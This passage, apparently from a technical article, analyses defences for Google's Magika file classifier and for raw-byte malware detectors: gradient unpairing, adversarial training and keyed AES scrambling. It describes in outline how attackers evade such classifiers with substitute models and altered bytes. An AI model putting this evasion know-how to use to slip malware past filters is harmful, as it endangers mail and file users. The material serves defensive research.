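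If the model recognises a file only by one short marker, an attacker can find where the first window begins by moving that marker. If the label changes when the marker moves from byte 180 to byte 179, the window probably begins at byte 180. When there are 400 possible starting positions, halving the range each time finds the right one in about nine probes. Real files contain many cues, so the results would be less clear and the attacker would need more probes.

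Probing reduced the computation needed to find files that transfer, though the attack still took more computation than attacking a model with ordinary windows. Probing also requires the attacker to see how the target classifies each file. Gmail doesn't display Magika's label, so an outsider would have to infer it from whether Gmail accepts or delivers the file. Gmail's behaviour does reveal some information. Nasr and colleagues originally confirmed that Gmail was using the public model by sending it several samples and comparing its behaviour with what the public version would do. But anyone who probes Gmail with malicious files risks losing the account, as they would with a query attack.

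### Making the gradients disagree

Changing the seed, architecture or window makes the two models different but doesn't control how they differ. Attackers exploit the similarity between the gradients of the public and private models, and Hong and colleagues' *similarity unpairing* reduces that similarity directly.

Hong and colleagues studied companies that keep a large model on their servers and put a smaller version on customers' phones. Compressing the large model is the easiest way to make the small one, but it leaves the two nearly identical from an attacker's point of view. When they stored a CIFAR-10 classifier's numbers with less precision, every attack that fooled the compressed copy also fooled the original. They also found that the cosine similarity between two models' gradients predicted how well attacks would transfer from one to the other.

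The defender leaves the private model alone and briefly retrains the public one to minimise

L = cross-entropy + λ · C_s.

*Cross-entropy* is the loss −ln p from before, calculated here for the public model to keep that model accurate. C_s is the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients. To compute it, the defender runs both models on the same training file, finds how fast each model's loss changes as each input number changes, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two resulting lists of slopes. λ sets the weight of this similarity.

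The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients. If the private model's slopes at two inputs are 3 and 4, a public model with slopes of 6 and 8 has a cosine of 1, so it would lead the attacker in the right direction. Slopes of −4 and 3 give a cosine of 0, and to a first approximation an attack that follows them does nothing to the private model. Slopes of −3 and −4 give a cosine of −1. The formula rewards that result most, but it could be bad for the defender, because an attacker who knew that the gradients pointed in opposite directions could reverse the changes that work on the public model.

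The choice of λ matters a great deal. Hong and colleagues obtained these results on CIFAR-10:

| λ | Accuracy of the retrained model | Transfer ratio, one-step attack | Transfer ratio, ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.22 | 0.86 |

At λ = 1, unpairing almost eliminated transfer and reduced accuracy by one percentage point. At λ = 10, accuracy collapsed and most of the transfer returned. The defence was also much less effective on ImageNet. After Hong and colleagues compressed a model and unpaired it, the ten-step ratio was still 0.91, and accuracy had fallen from 76% to 73%. They suggest that longer or more aggressive retraining might work better.

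Nasr and colleagues retrained the public Magika in this way for ten passes through the training data. Accuracy barely changed, and attacks made with the public model alone transferred less well to the retrained one. The researchers then assumed that the attacker knew about the defence and could use the same formula to make many more variants of the public model. Attacks made with an ensemble of these variants needed far fewer bytes to reach 90% success.

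Unpairing changes only the public model, so it does not hinder an attacker who ignores that model and trains substitutes from scratch. Such an attacker faces an ordinary retrained Magika. Hong and colleagues were explicit that they wanted only to keep publication from making the private model easier to attack, and they did not try to strengthen the private model itself.

### Why ordinary files keep their labels

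These defences largely preserve clean accuracy because none of them trains the private model on a harder task. Retraining with a new seed uses the same procedure as the original training. Many architectures can identify file types well, so the defender can choose one that is both different and accurate. Unpairing does not change the private model, and the cross-entropy term protects the public model's accuracy. Training a model to label altered files correctly, however, can make it worse on ordinary files.

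Moving the windows carries the most obvious risk, because a window that starts too late would miss the characters that identify a PDF, and a short script may leave the model little else to read. The model still reads 1,536 genuine bytes, though, and most formats have recognisable features in more than one place. Nasr and colleagues say these simple defences generally have good clean accuracy. A provider would want to check accuracy separately for each file type, since an average over 113 types could hide a serious loss in one.

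### What publishing a model gives each side

Publishing a model closely related to a private one can be almost as bad as publishing the private model itself. Hong and colleagues measured how many queries an attacker needed to fool a private CIFAR-10 classifier. Attackers with no public model needed about 3,000 on average and succeeded in 28% of attempts, while those with a compressed copy needed about 14 and succeeded every time. Hong and colleagues also found that Amazon's SageMaker Edge service produced small models that behaved identically to the large ones on its servers. Attacks made on the small model from Google's AutoML service rarely worked on the large one, partly because the researchers could only approximate the small model's gradients.

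They advise treating a server model as insecure if its owner has already released a smaller version of it. They leave open whether releasing a series of slightly different versions increases the risk. That question matters for Magika, which has had several public versions, because an attacker could add each one to an ensemble without having to train it. How much an old version would help the attacker depends on how closely the private model resembles it.

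Withholding only the parameters would not have protected Gmail for long, because attackers needed only Magika's design, its training method and similar files to build the ensembles that defeated the new seed and the secret offsets. To withhold those too, Google would have had to keep the whole project secret.

That would have deprived other defenders of a useful tool. According to Google, people download Magika more than a million times a month, and Fratantonio and colleagues list the malware-sharing project abuse.ch among its users. But a private variant in Gmail doesn't protect these users. Unless an organisation trains its own variant, it is routing files with a model whose parameters attackers can download.

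Nasr and colleagues argue that openness also lets researchers find weaknesses and develop better defences. They published the code for their defence but withheld the code for their attack, though universities can ask for it. Their own work is only modest evidence for the benefits of outside scrutiny, because Google could have run the same study on a secret model. They did the work at Google and Google DeepMind, several of them had helped to build Magika, and Gmail gave them permission to test the live system.

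With a public release, the defender at least knows which models most attackers will start from. Sitawarin and colleagues used this knowledge to train private image classifiers on attacks made with a few public models. On ImageNet, their classifier was right 63% of the time under the strongest of 264 attacks, compared with 0% for an undefended one. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 80.4% to 78.6%. It also resisted most attacks made with public models it had not been trained against. A white-box attack could still reduce the accuracy of such classifiers to 0%, and Sitawarin and colleagues warn that a well-funded attacker who trains a private substitute may get around the defence. Training a substitute for a large image classifier takes considerable resources, but training one for Magika takes only files that anyone can collect and a network of about 1 MB.

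## Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

Changing the seed, the architecture or the window makes Gmail's model different from the public one but no less fragile. *Adversarial training* tries to reduce that fragility. The defender alters files to fool the classifier, labels them correctly, and trains the classifier on them along with ordinary files. Nasr and colleagues call it the most successful defence against adversarial examples, but they dropped it for Gmail after one set of experiments, partly because a model trained to resist ten altered bytes mislabelled about three times as many ordinary files.

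### Training on the worst version of each file

Ordinary training looks for the parameters, written θ, that make the average loss on the training files as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the most damaging change to each file that the budget allows. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, combine the two aims. In slightly adapted notation, the defender chooses θ to minimise the average, over all training files x with correct labels y, of

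(1 − λ) × loss(f_θ(x), y) + λ × max loss(f_θ(x′), y),

where the maximum runs over every altered file x′ in P(x), the set of versions the attacker may make. For Magika, P(x) contains every version that differs from x in at most k bytes. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the defender's, which is why researchers call this a *min-max* objective. The weight λ sets how much the altered files count, and a common choice is 0.5.

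Suppose a model gives the malicious PDF a PDF probability of 0.98 when the file is unchanged and 0.10 after the worst allowed change. The losses are 0.02 and 2.30, and with λ = 0.5 they average 1.16. Another set of parameters gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70, so the losses are 0.05 and 0.36 and the average is 0.20. Training will favour the second set because its average loss is lower, even though it lowers the probability for the unchanged file. At 0.95 the PDF is still labelled correctly, but the same shift can make the model mislabel a file that it had barely classified correctly. If this happens to enough files, clean accuracy falls.

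Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, because at k = 5 each 1,536-byte input has about 8 × 10²⁵ altered versions. The defender therefore runs an attack, such as the greedy search, and treats the worst version it finds as the worst possible. The classifier isn't trained on changes the search misses, so adversarial training does not prove that a smaller or cleverer attack will fail.

### One training step for Magika

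Nasr and colleagues trained a private model with the same architecture as the public one. Each step went as follows:

1. Take a batch of ordinary files with their correct labels.
2. Run the greedy search on each file against the public Magika, raising that model's loss until k bytes have changed.
3. Add the altered file to the batch under its original label. An altered PDF still counts as a PDF.
4. Adjust the private model's parameters to lower its average loss on the whole batch, ordinary and altered files together.

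They did this with budgets of 5, 10 and 15 bytes, for up to 100 passes through the training data. For each budget they kept the version with the best average accuracy on the test set. Using the test set to choose the model inflates the results slightly.

Step 2 departs from the min-max objective, which uses the change that most damages the model being trained. That change shifts as the model's parameters do. Nasr and colleagues instead attacked the public model, which stayed fixed. The private model could therefore do well by learning to ignore the changes that fool the public Magika, while remaining vulnerable to others. Attacking the public model suits their threat model, in which attackers start from the public release, and resembles what Sitawarin and colleagues did with image classifiers. But it means their results don't show what the full method would achieve on Magika.

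An experiment on Windows malware suggests that the difference can be large. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, compared a single round of attack and retraining with repeated rounds, in which the attacker went after each newly retrained detector. The attack program picked from a list of changes, such as appending harmless content or renaming a program's sections, and learned which ones worked. It succeeded against the following shares of the test malware in three families:

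| Malware family | No adversarial training | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 96% | 6% | 0% |
| Strab | 77% | 45% | 2% |
| DCRat | 96% | 90% | 0% |

For DCRat, one round of adversarial training barely helped because the attacker found other changes that worked. The attacker ran out of such changes only after three rounds. Accuracy on unmodified files didn't fall for any malware family, and for Strab it rose from 90% to 98%.

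The experiment was small, though. Each family had 250 malicious and 250 harmless samples, and the 2% for Strab is one file out of 53. The detectors were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and Jurečková and colleagues used the same attack program for training and testing. Telling one malware family from harmless software is also easier than telling 113 file types apart. Expecting the same from Magika would be rash, but the DCRat result is a good reason not to judge adversarial training only by how well it works against one fixed model.

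### What Magika gained and lost

Adversarial training made the private Magika harder to fool with changes to a few bytes, and training with larger byte budgets helped more. But when the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered, attacks succeeded almost every time.

This is a serious weakness because a typical PDF has hundreds of free bytes. An attacker facing a model trained at k = 10 can change 20 or 50 bytes using the same procedure and a somewhat longer search.

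Clean accuracy was 99% without adversarial training, 97% at k = 10, and below 90% at k = 15. The drop to 97% triples the error rate. Nasr and colleagues describe this drop as marginal, which it would be on many tasks, but it matters more for a gating classifier. If these percentages applied directly to Gmail and Drive, the classifier would mislabel 3 billion of every 100 billion files instead of 1 billion, and more than 10 billion at k = 15.

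The accuracy percentages don't apply directly to real traffic, because the test set has ten files of each type and real traffic is much less balanced. On 1,130 files, 99% accuracy means about 11 errors and 97% means about 34, so the two-point loss is a difference of about 23 files. Chance alone could move it by about a point either way. More importantly, if the model had stopped recognising two file types altogether, they would account for 20 of the 23. Per 100 billion files, those two types would add 10 million errors if they made up 0.01% of traffic, but 20 billion if they made up 20%. A provider considering this defence would need the accuracy for each type, weighted by how often the type arrives.

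Wrong labels on ordinary files also let malware through. Most people who send malicious PDFs have probably never heard of Magika, and a less accurate gate misroutes some of their files for free. Suppose adversarial training cut the misrouting of deliberately altered malware from 90% to 20%, an illustrative figure, and raised the misrouting of all other malware by two percentage points. If a share q of malware is altered to fool the gate, the training reduces the total only when

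0.70 × q > 0.02 × (1 − q),

which means when q is above 2.8%, or about one malicious file in 36. Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that real attackers mostly use simpler tactics suggests that the true share could well be lower. A provider might still accept the trade if the few attackers with the skill to fool Magika also did the most damage.

Another reason Nasr and colleagues stopped was that an attacker who knows about the defence can train substitute models in the same way and attack those, just as attackers can copy a new seed or a shifted window. The accuracy loss would remain after the defence stopped working.

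### Detectors that read whole programs

Adversarial training has worked better in malware detectors that read a program's raw bytes. Lucas and colleagues worked mainly with MalConv, which reads up to 2 MB of a program. They used adversarial training partly because an existing defence, hiding a random quarter of the program's code bytes, had lowered accuracy too much.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a malware detector, because even a low rate of false alarms would overwhelm its users. Researchers therefore fix the *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of harmless programs that the detector flags, and report the *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of malware it catches at that setting. At an FPR of 0.1%, or one false alarm per 1,000 harmless programs, the original MalConv caught 96.1% of malware.

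Lucas and colleagues trained against three attacks that keep a program working. IPR swaps instructions for equivalent ones. Disp moves code elsewhere in the program and fills the gaps with instructions that mislead the detector but don't affect what the program does. The Kreuk attack adds misleading bytes at the end of the file. In every test the attacker had the detector's parameters, which made defense harder than it was against the transfer attacks on the adversarially trained Magika.

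In the best cases, adversarial training cut the success rate of the Disp attack from 90% to 5%, of IPR from 26% to 6%, and of Kreuk from 84% to 30%. These figures come from separate models, each tested against the same attack it was trained on. For a single model trained on all three attacks, the success rates were 14% for Disp, 13% for IPR and 21% for Kreuk, and the model detected 91.2% of malware.

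#### Why the training took so much computing

A Magika training example only has to raise the loss, so the attack can set bytes freely. Lucas and colleagues wanted examples that would still run. Making one with IPR meant analysing the program's code and checking each change, which took an average of 4,424 seconds in earlier work. One pass through their training data required 55,000 batches of four altered programs each, which would take about 31 years at that rate.

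They cut this to between one and ten days per pass by rewriting slow parts of the attack code, spreading the work over more than 140 parallel processes on 13 servers, and stopping each attack early. A full attack could go over a program up to 200 times, but the first few rounds had most of the effect, so training used between one and ten rounds. The resulting models still resisted full-length attacks.

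Adversarial training helps because it shows the model the particular changes that exploit its weaknesses. Random changes would have been simpler to use but hardly helped. Training on randomly displaced code lowered Disp's success rate only from 90% to 78%, while training on changes chosen to mislead the detector lowered it to 13%. Random instruction swaps gave no protection against IPR.

#### Budgets that stretched

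Training on programs that had grown by 1% also protected against Disp and Kreuk attacks that added 3% or 5%, but Magika's protection did not extend beyond the budget used in training. Nobody has tested why the two differ. One plausible reason is that Lucas and colleagues attacked the model as it trained rather than a fixed copy. Another is that a larger Kreuk attack makes the same kind of change over a longer stretch at the end of the file, which a model that has learned to discount such stretches can handle, whereas an eleventh altered byte in Magika's input can be almost anywhere.

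Training on examples with larger changes could also backfire. When Lucas and colleagues added Kreuk examples with 3% and 5% growth to the training, TPR at 0.1% FPR fell to 17%, and the attacks succeeded more often than before. These failures are connected because a model that can no longer separate harmless programs from malware needs a higher alarm threshold to keep false alarms at one in 1,000. An attacker then doesn't have to lower a program's score as much to get under the threshold.

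### Training on programs that don't run

Making working examples took up nearly all the time, so Lucas and colleagues also tried training without them. Their first attempt, *Greedy* training, overwrote the most influential 1% of a program's bytes with misleading values, without checking whether the program would still run. It was fast, but it protected less than training on real attacks did and lowered TPR to 86%.

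*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) improved this into a method called *GreedyBlock*. For each example, it scores how much every byte contributes to the detector's answer and selects one to five contiguous blocks with the highest scores. It fills these blocks with random values, then adjusts the values along the gradient to raise the loss, stopping after ten steps or as soon as the detector gives the wrong answer.

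Three other changes probably matter as much as the blocks. Only one program per batch is altered, compared with half the batch in the earlier training, so ordinary programs keep most of their influence. The network also trains with *dropout*, which randomly blanks out part of its input and internal values so that it can't rely too heavily on a few bytes. Some of the models also trained for longer, with smaller budgets.

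The table below compares the most robust model from each method. Its second column gives the success rate of the strongest of seven attacks: IPR, Disp with three budgets, and Kreuk with three budgets.

| Training | Strongest attack's success | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MalConv | 99% | 96% | – |
| IPR | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Disp | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Kreuk | 80% | 87% | 6 days |
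| IPR, Disp and Kreuk | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| Greedy | 79% | 76% | 2 days |
| GreedyBlock | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

The Kreuk-trained model limited the largest Kreuk attack to a 50% success rate, but the largest Disp attack still fooled it 80% of the time. GreedyBlock did better than every earlier method against the strongest attack and lost no measurable accuracy on ordinary programs. Its examples don't run, but a detector that only reads bytes can't detect this.

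The 17% is probably somewhat optimistic. Lucas and colleagues trained 375 models with different settings, attacked them all with the same 100 malicious programs, and reported the most robust model. Picking the best of 375 scores favours models that happened to do well on those programs, so testing the chosen model on new programs would be fairer. The "hours" in the paper's title applies only to the quicker models, since the most robust one took almost 11 days on one server. Neither point changes the ranking much, because the strongest attack succeeded twice as often against the next best method, which also took 16 times as long.

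### Attacks the model hasn't seen

An attacker can use a different attack from the one the defender trained on. In the comparison above, the largest Kreuk attack succeeded 94% of the time against the model trained on IPR, compared with 95% against the original MalConv. Teaching a detector that two instructions are equivalent evidently does little to make it ignore junk at the end of a file.

Training against one attack sometimes protects against another. Disp and Kreuk both insert runs of bytes chosen to mislead the classifier, and training on Disp lowered the success rate of the largest Kreuk attack from 95% to 71%. Lucas and colleagues also tested their model trained on all three attacks against unfamiliar changes, including renamed sections and broken checksums. It recognised 49% of the altered malware, compared with 23% for the original model, but missed the other 51%.

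Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues studied the question more systematically in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024). They built a framework called Rubik and used it to train more than 1,000 Android malware detectors, varying the data, the features, the type of classifier and the training attack. They tested the detectors with two attacks that produce working apps: PK-Greedy, which requires full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which requires none.

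One deep network used DREBIN's features, a very long list of which each app has only a few. When trained on PK-Greedy, it scored 63.6% for robustness gained against PK-Greedy and 0.3% against EvadeDroid. When trained on JSMA, an attack that alters an app's listed features without checking that a real app could have them, it scored 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. With RAMDA, a shorter and denser set of features, training on EvadeDroid protected deep networks well against both PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid.

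Bostani and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the features changed during training and those changed in the later attack. They counted how often each feature changed in each case. When the same features were important in both, the protection tended to carry over, whether or not the training examples could have been real apps. A short list of features makes overlap more likely because the attacker has fewer features to change.

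They also warn against comparing raw success rates when models start from different levels. Their measure divides the improvement by the most improvement possible:

relative gain = (robustness after training − robustness before) / (100% − robustness before).

Lucas and colleagues' best results on this scale are gains of 94% against Disp, 77% against IPR and 64% against Kreuk. IPR's success rate fell from 26% to 6%, which is a smaller drop in percentage points than Kreuk's but a larger share of the attack's original success.

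Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *How to Train your Antivirus* that adversarial training biases a model towards the changes it trained on and can even weaken it against others. They conclude that defenders should train on the full range of changes that attackers can really make, and possibly on nothing else. The evidence supports training on that full range, but excluding everything else is harder to defend, because GreedyBlock and JSMA both gave useful protection with examples that no attacker could have sent. Training examples seem to help when they disturb the same parts of the input as real attacks.

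### Malware that arrives later

Malware also changes naturally over time. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) used Windows malware from 2024. Between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. They used a detector that converts each program to an image and classifies the image. They updated it every month with 500 recent labelled samples and tested it on the following month's malware.

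They tried two attacks. PGD uses the detector's parameters to adjust every pixel slightly, and the resulting image may not correspond to any working program. MalGuise changes the program itself, rerouting some of its internal calls through added code, with access only to the detector's score. Without adversarial training, PGD always succeeded and MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time.

Training on MalGuise versions of the recent samples cut the attack's success rate on the next month's malware to 5.1%. The detector caught 70.0% of unaltered malware, almost the same as before. So the protection lasted at least a month and covered many new families. But each detector had just been updated with fresh samples, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the protection would fade without updates.

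Adding attacked versions of the older samples as well was not worthwhile against MalGuise. The attack's success fell only to 3.2%, while the share of ordinary malware caught fell to 31.3% and each update took 18.4 hours instead of about 45 minutes. Against PGD, however, the older samples were essential. Training with them at the smaller of two budgets cut the attack's success to 3.2%, compared with 28.6% without them.

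Neither kind of training helped reliably against the other attack. PGD still fooled every MalGuise-trained detector every time. The PGD results also look much like Magika's. When the attacker changed pixels by four times the trained amount, the attack's success rate rose from 3.2% to 75.9%. Training at the larger amount lowered it to 12.1%, but the detector then caught 57.5% of ordinary malware, compared with 70.3% for the undefended one. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of a model and a threat together.

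### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Accuracy and robustness sometimes conflict. Suppose a C file and a C++ file differ in only 20 of the bytes that Magika reads. An attacker who can change up to 10 bytes can turn either file into the same input by changing half of those 20. A classifier that labeled both files correctly and resisted every 10-byte change would have to label that input both C and C++. It can't, so it must either mislabel one of the original files or let an attack on one of them succeed.

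The same conflict arises whenever two files of different types differ in 2k bytes or fewer. That limit is 10 bytes at k = 5 and 30 at k = 15, so a larger budget brings more pairs into conflict. If no such pairs exist, a classifier can in principle be perfectly accurate and resist every change within the budget. Whether a task has this trade-off therefore depends first on how far apart its classes are.

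The loss of accuracy also depends on which changes count as attacks. If an attacker may overwrite any byte of a PDF, some of the altered files will no longer be PDFs, and training the model to call them PDFs teaches it something false. If the attacker may change only the bytes that the format leaves free, the altered file is still a PDF, and the only real conflicts over labels come from files that are valid in two formats at once. Nasr and colleagues suggest designing the training around each format's free bytes but haven't tried it.

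The type of model makes a large difference too. Bostani and colleagues measured these F1 scores on ordinary apps, with budgets that varied from row to row:

| Classifier and features | No adversarial training | Trained on PGD | Trained on PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network, DREBIN | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.1% |
| Linear model, DREBIN | 86.1% | 72.6% | 85.1% |
| Deep network, RAMDA | 82.8% | 81.5% | 82.6% |
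| Linear model, RAMDA | 71.3% | 51.8% | 70.9% |

A linear model adds up a fixed weight for each feature, so it can learn to detect altered malware only by shifting its whole boundary, which causes it to misclassify ordinary apps as malware. A deep network can bend its boundary around the altered examples. Training on working apps preserved accuracy in all four rows, but for linear models this was partly because the training had so little effect. On DREBIN's features, a linear model trained on EvadeDroid had a robustness gain of only 0.5% against PK-Greedy.

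Small changes in the training settings can affect robust accuracy in ways that are hard to predict. One decision tree in the Rubik study had 58.1% robust accuracy after training with a budget of 50 changes, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60. Magika's results at three budgets may therefore be only a rough guide to its results at budgets in between.

Some of the accuracy loss from adversarial training comes from stopping too soon. Lucas and colleagues' detectors caught an average of 89.8% of malware after 10,000 batches of training on Disp and 94.8% after 55,000. The detectors had gained most of their protection by 10,000 batches, so a defender who stopped there would have blamed robustness for a loss that further training mostly repaired. GreedyBlock then removed the remaining loss, at least on the programs they tested.

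Several of these causes could apply to Magika at once. It is a small network, and its 113 types include text formats that can look much alike. Magic bytes such as %PDF- are also so short that an attacker with a budget of five can erase them. A model trained against that attacker has to rely on evidence elsewhere in the file, which is often weaker. Nasr and colleagues tried only one architecture and one way of making examples, so they can't say how much each cause contributed. A recipe closer to GreedyBlock might well lose less than two points at k = 10.

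Adversarial training would still have to withstand changes to many more bytes to hinder an attacker who controls 464 of a PDF's first 512. A model that withstood changes to all 464 could rely on only the other 48 in that part of the file. It would then depend more on the fixed markers that `file` and other older tools check, and less on the wider evidence that made Magika more accurate than those tools.

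## Scrambling the input with a secret key

Secret window offsets failed because an attacker didn't have to guess them exactly, and adversarial training reduced accuracy too much. For the model they deployed in Gmail, Nasr and colleagues wanted a secret that had far more possible values and would make gradients differ between models without special training. They chose *keyed preprocessing*, which scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the classifier reads them. In their main test, an attacker who could change 50 bytes and had 512 substitute models, each trained under a different key, fooled the target only about 20% of the time.

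### From a file to 96 scrambled blocks

The scrambling comes from a widely used cipher. *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, the specification from the US standards agency NIST, defines a function that uses a key to turn 16 bytes into 16 other bytes. The function repeats a short sequence of operations, called a *round*, 10, 12 or 14 times, depending on the length of the key. Gmail's classifier uses a single round.

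A malicious PDF now goes through these steps:

1. The software takes 1,536 bytes from the start, middle and end of the file.
2. It cuts them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
3. It runs each block through one round of AES, using the same secret key every time.
4. It puts the scrambled blocks back in their original order and passes them to the network, which returns a probability for each file type as usual.

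Every training file goes through the same steps, so the network learns what scrambled PDFs look like and the files don't have to be unscrambled. The provider keeps the key and the network's parameters secret. To change the key, the provider has to train a new network, because the old one only works on bytes scrambled with the old key.

The extra step takes less than a microsecond per file, compared with 5.77 milliseconds for Magika as a whole. For 100 billion files a week, it would add less than 28 hours of one processor's time to a load that already keeps about 950 processors busy. Nasr and colleagues report that even three rounds add well under a millisecond, so speed does not limit the number of rounds.

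### What happens inside a round

AES writes the 16 bytes into a grid of four rows and four columns, filling one column at a time. It then uses four operations:

- *AddRoundKey* combines each byte with a byte derived from the key. It compares the two bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.
- *SubBytes* replaces each byte with another, using a fixed public table of 256 entries.
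- *ShiftRows* moves the second row one place to the left, the third row two places and the fourth row three. Bytes that drop off the left end reappear on the right.
- *MixColumns* replaces the four bytes of each column with four different combinations of them, so that every new byte depends on all four old ones.

AES adds key material once before the first round and again at the end of every round.

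Suppose an attacker changes the letter A to B in a PDF comment, and the letter is the sixth byte of its block. Computers store A as 65 and B as 66. If the key byte for that place is 18, AddRoundKey turns 65 into 83 and 66 into 80. SubBytes then turns 83 into 237 and 80 into 83. The sixth byte is in the second row and second column, so ShiftRows moves it to the first column. MixColumns spreads the difference to all four bytes of that column, flipping 22 of their 32 bits, although A and B differ in only two bits. The final AddRoundKey alters both versions in the same way, so the difference remains. The other 12 bytes of the block are the same in both versions.

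*Differential Fault Analysis on A.E.S* recovers AES keys from a computation with one faulty byte, using the same spread from one byte to four.

AES leaves MixColumns out of its last round, so running NIST's procedure with the number of rounds set to one would do no mixing, and changing A to B would alter one scrambled byte instead of four. Nasr and colleagues call their transformation a modified version of AES and credit it with spreading small changes, which suggests that they kept the mixing, but their description isn't clear enough to be sure.

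The table shows how many of a block's 16 scrambled bytes change when one input byte changes:

| Rounds | MixColumns in every round | No MixColumns in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 |

The number of changed bytes rises from 4 to 16 because ShiftRows moves the four to different columns, and MixColumns then spreads each change over its new column.

### Why a network can still recognise a scrambled PDF

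Good encryption makes its output look random, and no classifier can learn from random bytes. *Packet Inspection Transformer* (2024) tested this with a model that separates malicious network packets from harmless ones. After full AES encryption, with a new random starting value for each packet, the model was right 50.4% of the time, about as often as random guessing. No other method tested did better.

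One round with a fixed key leaves the network much more to learn from, because the same 16 bytes always produce the same scrambled block, and blocks that are nearly the same usually produce similar ones. For example, if the first 16 bytes of two PDFs differ only because one begins with %PDF-1.4 and the other with %PDF-1.5, 12 of the 16 scrambled bytes still match after one round with mixing. After two rounds none match, so the network has to learn each version of the header as a separate pattern. The more a format's opening varies, the more patterns there are and the fewer training examples the network gets of each.

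Some fixed scrambles don't reduce a network's accuracy. *An Encryption Method of ConvMixer Models without Performance Degradation* (2022) shuffled and inverted the pixels of images with a secret key and adapted an image classifier to match. The classifier was right on 90.46% of scrambled images, the same as an ordinary classifier on ordinary images, but it was right on only 11.41% of unscrambled images. Shuffling and inverting are simple enough that a network's first layer can compensate for them completely. MixColumns is harder to compensate for, because recovering one original byte takes all four scrambled bytes in its column.

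Scrambling should do the least harm to file types with fixed markers in fixed places. Magika strips whitespace from the start of a file, so a PDF's header normally begins at the first byte of the first block. But the word "function" in a JavaScript file can begin at any of 16 positions within a block, and each position gives a different scrambled result. With mixing, the result also depends on the surrounding bytes. Scrambling could therefore do more harm to text formats, where Magika had most of its advantage over older tools.

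Nasr and colleagues suspect that their method works because file types differ so much that many of the differences remain after scrambling. They warn that it might reduce accuracy far more on tasks with subtler patterns. Telling malicious PDFs from harmless ones may well be such a task, so we can't assume that the defence would work as well for the scanners as for the gating classifier that selects them.

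#### Chaining the blocks

Scrambling each block separately is called *electronic codebook* mode, or ECB. Cryptographers usually avoid it because blocks that repeat in a file also repeat in the encrypted version, but this weakness is useful for a classifier.

Nasr and colleagues also tried *cipher block chaining*, or CBC, which combines each block with the scrambled version of the previous one before scrambling it. They found that this made the model much less useful. The reason is that a change in one block spreads to every later block. With mixing, changing one byte in the first block alters four bytes of that block's output, all 16 bytes of the second block's, and nearly every byte of the remaining 94 blocks'. Two PDFs with identical endings would have almost entirely different scrambled endings if their first blocks differed by one letter. Even without mixing, changing one byte in the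 first block would alter a byte in each of the 96 blocks.

#### What one round costs

Nasr and colleagues report that one round of AES in ECB mode does not heavily affect accuracy, while further rounds reduce it significantly. They don't give an accuracy figure for any number of rounds, so it is rather unclear how much accuracy the deployed setting loses, especially as they also call the two-point loss from adversarial training marginal. If one round lowered accuracy from 99% to 98%, the number of mislabelled files would double. Google engineers judged the loss acceptable for Gmail, which is some evidence that it was small on the files Gmail receives.

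### An attack with 512 other keys

The attacker has the same knowledge in this test as in the tests of the simpler defences. This includes the fact that the private model scrambles its input with one round of AES, but not the key.

Nasr and colleagues trained 512 substitute models for this attacker, each with its own key and seed and on a different sample of a large collection of files. They ran the ensemble search on all 512 at once and tested the altered files on a target whose key none of the substitutes shared. With 50 bytes changed, about 20% of the attacks succeeded.

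An attacker with a single substitute and 10 bytes got 35% of files past a classifier that was simply retrained with a new seed. When the classifier used a secret key, even hundreds of substitutes and 50 bytes got only about 20% of files through, so the key is a much better secret than a new seed.

The comparison with secret offsets is less direct because the ensembles that defeated the offsets had up to 4,096 substitutes, eight times as many as this one. Success against every other secret rose as the attacker added models, so it would probably keep rising beyond 512 here too. With 4,096 substitutes, it would reach 26% if each doubling added two percentage points and 50% if each added ten.

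#### Are the remaining failures really transfer?

Nasr and colleagues suggest that some of the errors that remain at large budgets may be unrelated to the substitutes. The target makes mistakes even on ordinary files, and altering 50 bytes makes a file less ordinary. Mixing makes the effect of a change harder for an attacker to predict, but it also makes each change bigger. If the scramble includes mixing, 50 altered bytes in different columns change 200 of the bytes that the network reads, or 13% of its input. A model might mislabel a file changed that much whatever values the attacker picked.

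A test could separate the two explanations by replacing the bytes at the same 50 positions in the same files with random values, then subtracting the resulting error rate from the 20%. If random changes caused nearly as many errors, the 512 substitutes would have contributed almost nothing. That would suggest that the key was effective against them but that the network is easily disrupted by random changes. The distinction matters little to an attacker, who benefits from a wrong label whatever caused it.

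Nasr and colleagues conclude that having the open-source model gives an attacker no advantage against a private version defended this way. Their experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, that adversarial examples made on models trained under other keys transfer poorly to the target. The attacker built those models using the architecture and training method from the public release, which someone without the release would have had to work out first. The researchers don't claim to stop every transfer attack, and they accept that examples made on entirely unrelated models might still work.

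The success rate may also overstate the danger to real PDFs, because the search could apparently change any byte, while a real attacker has to keep the file working.

### Earlier keyed defences for images

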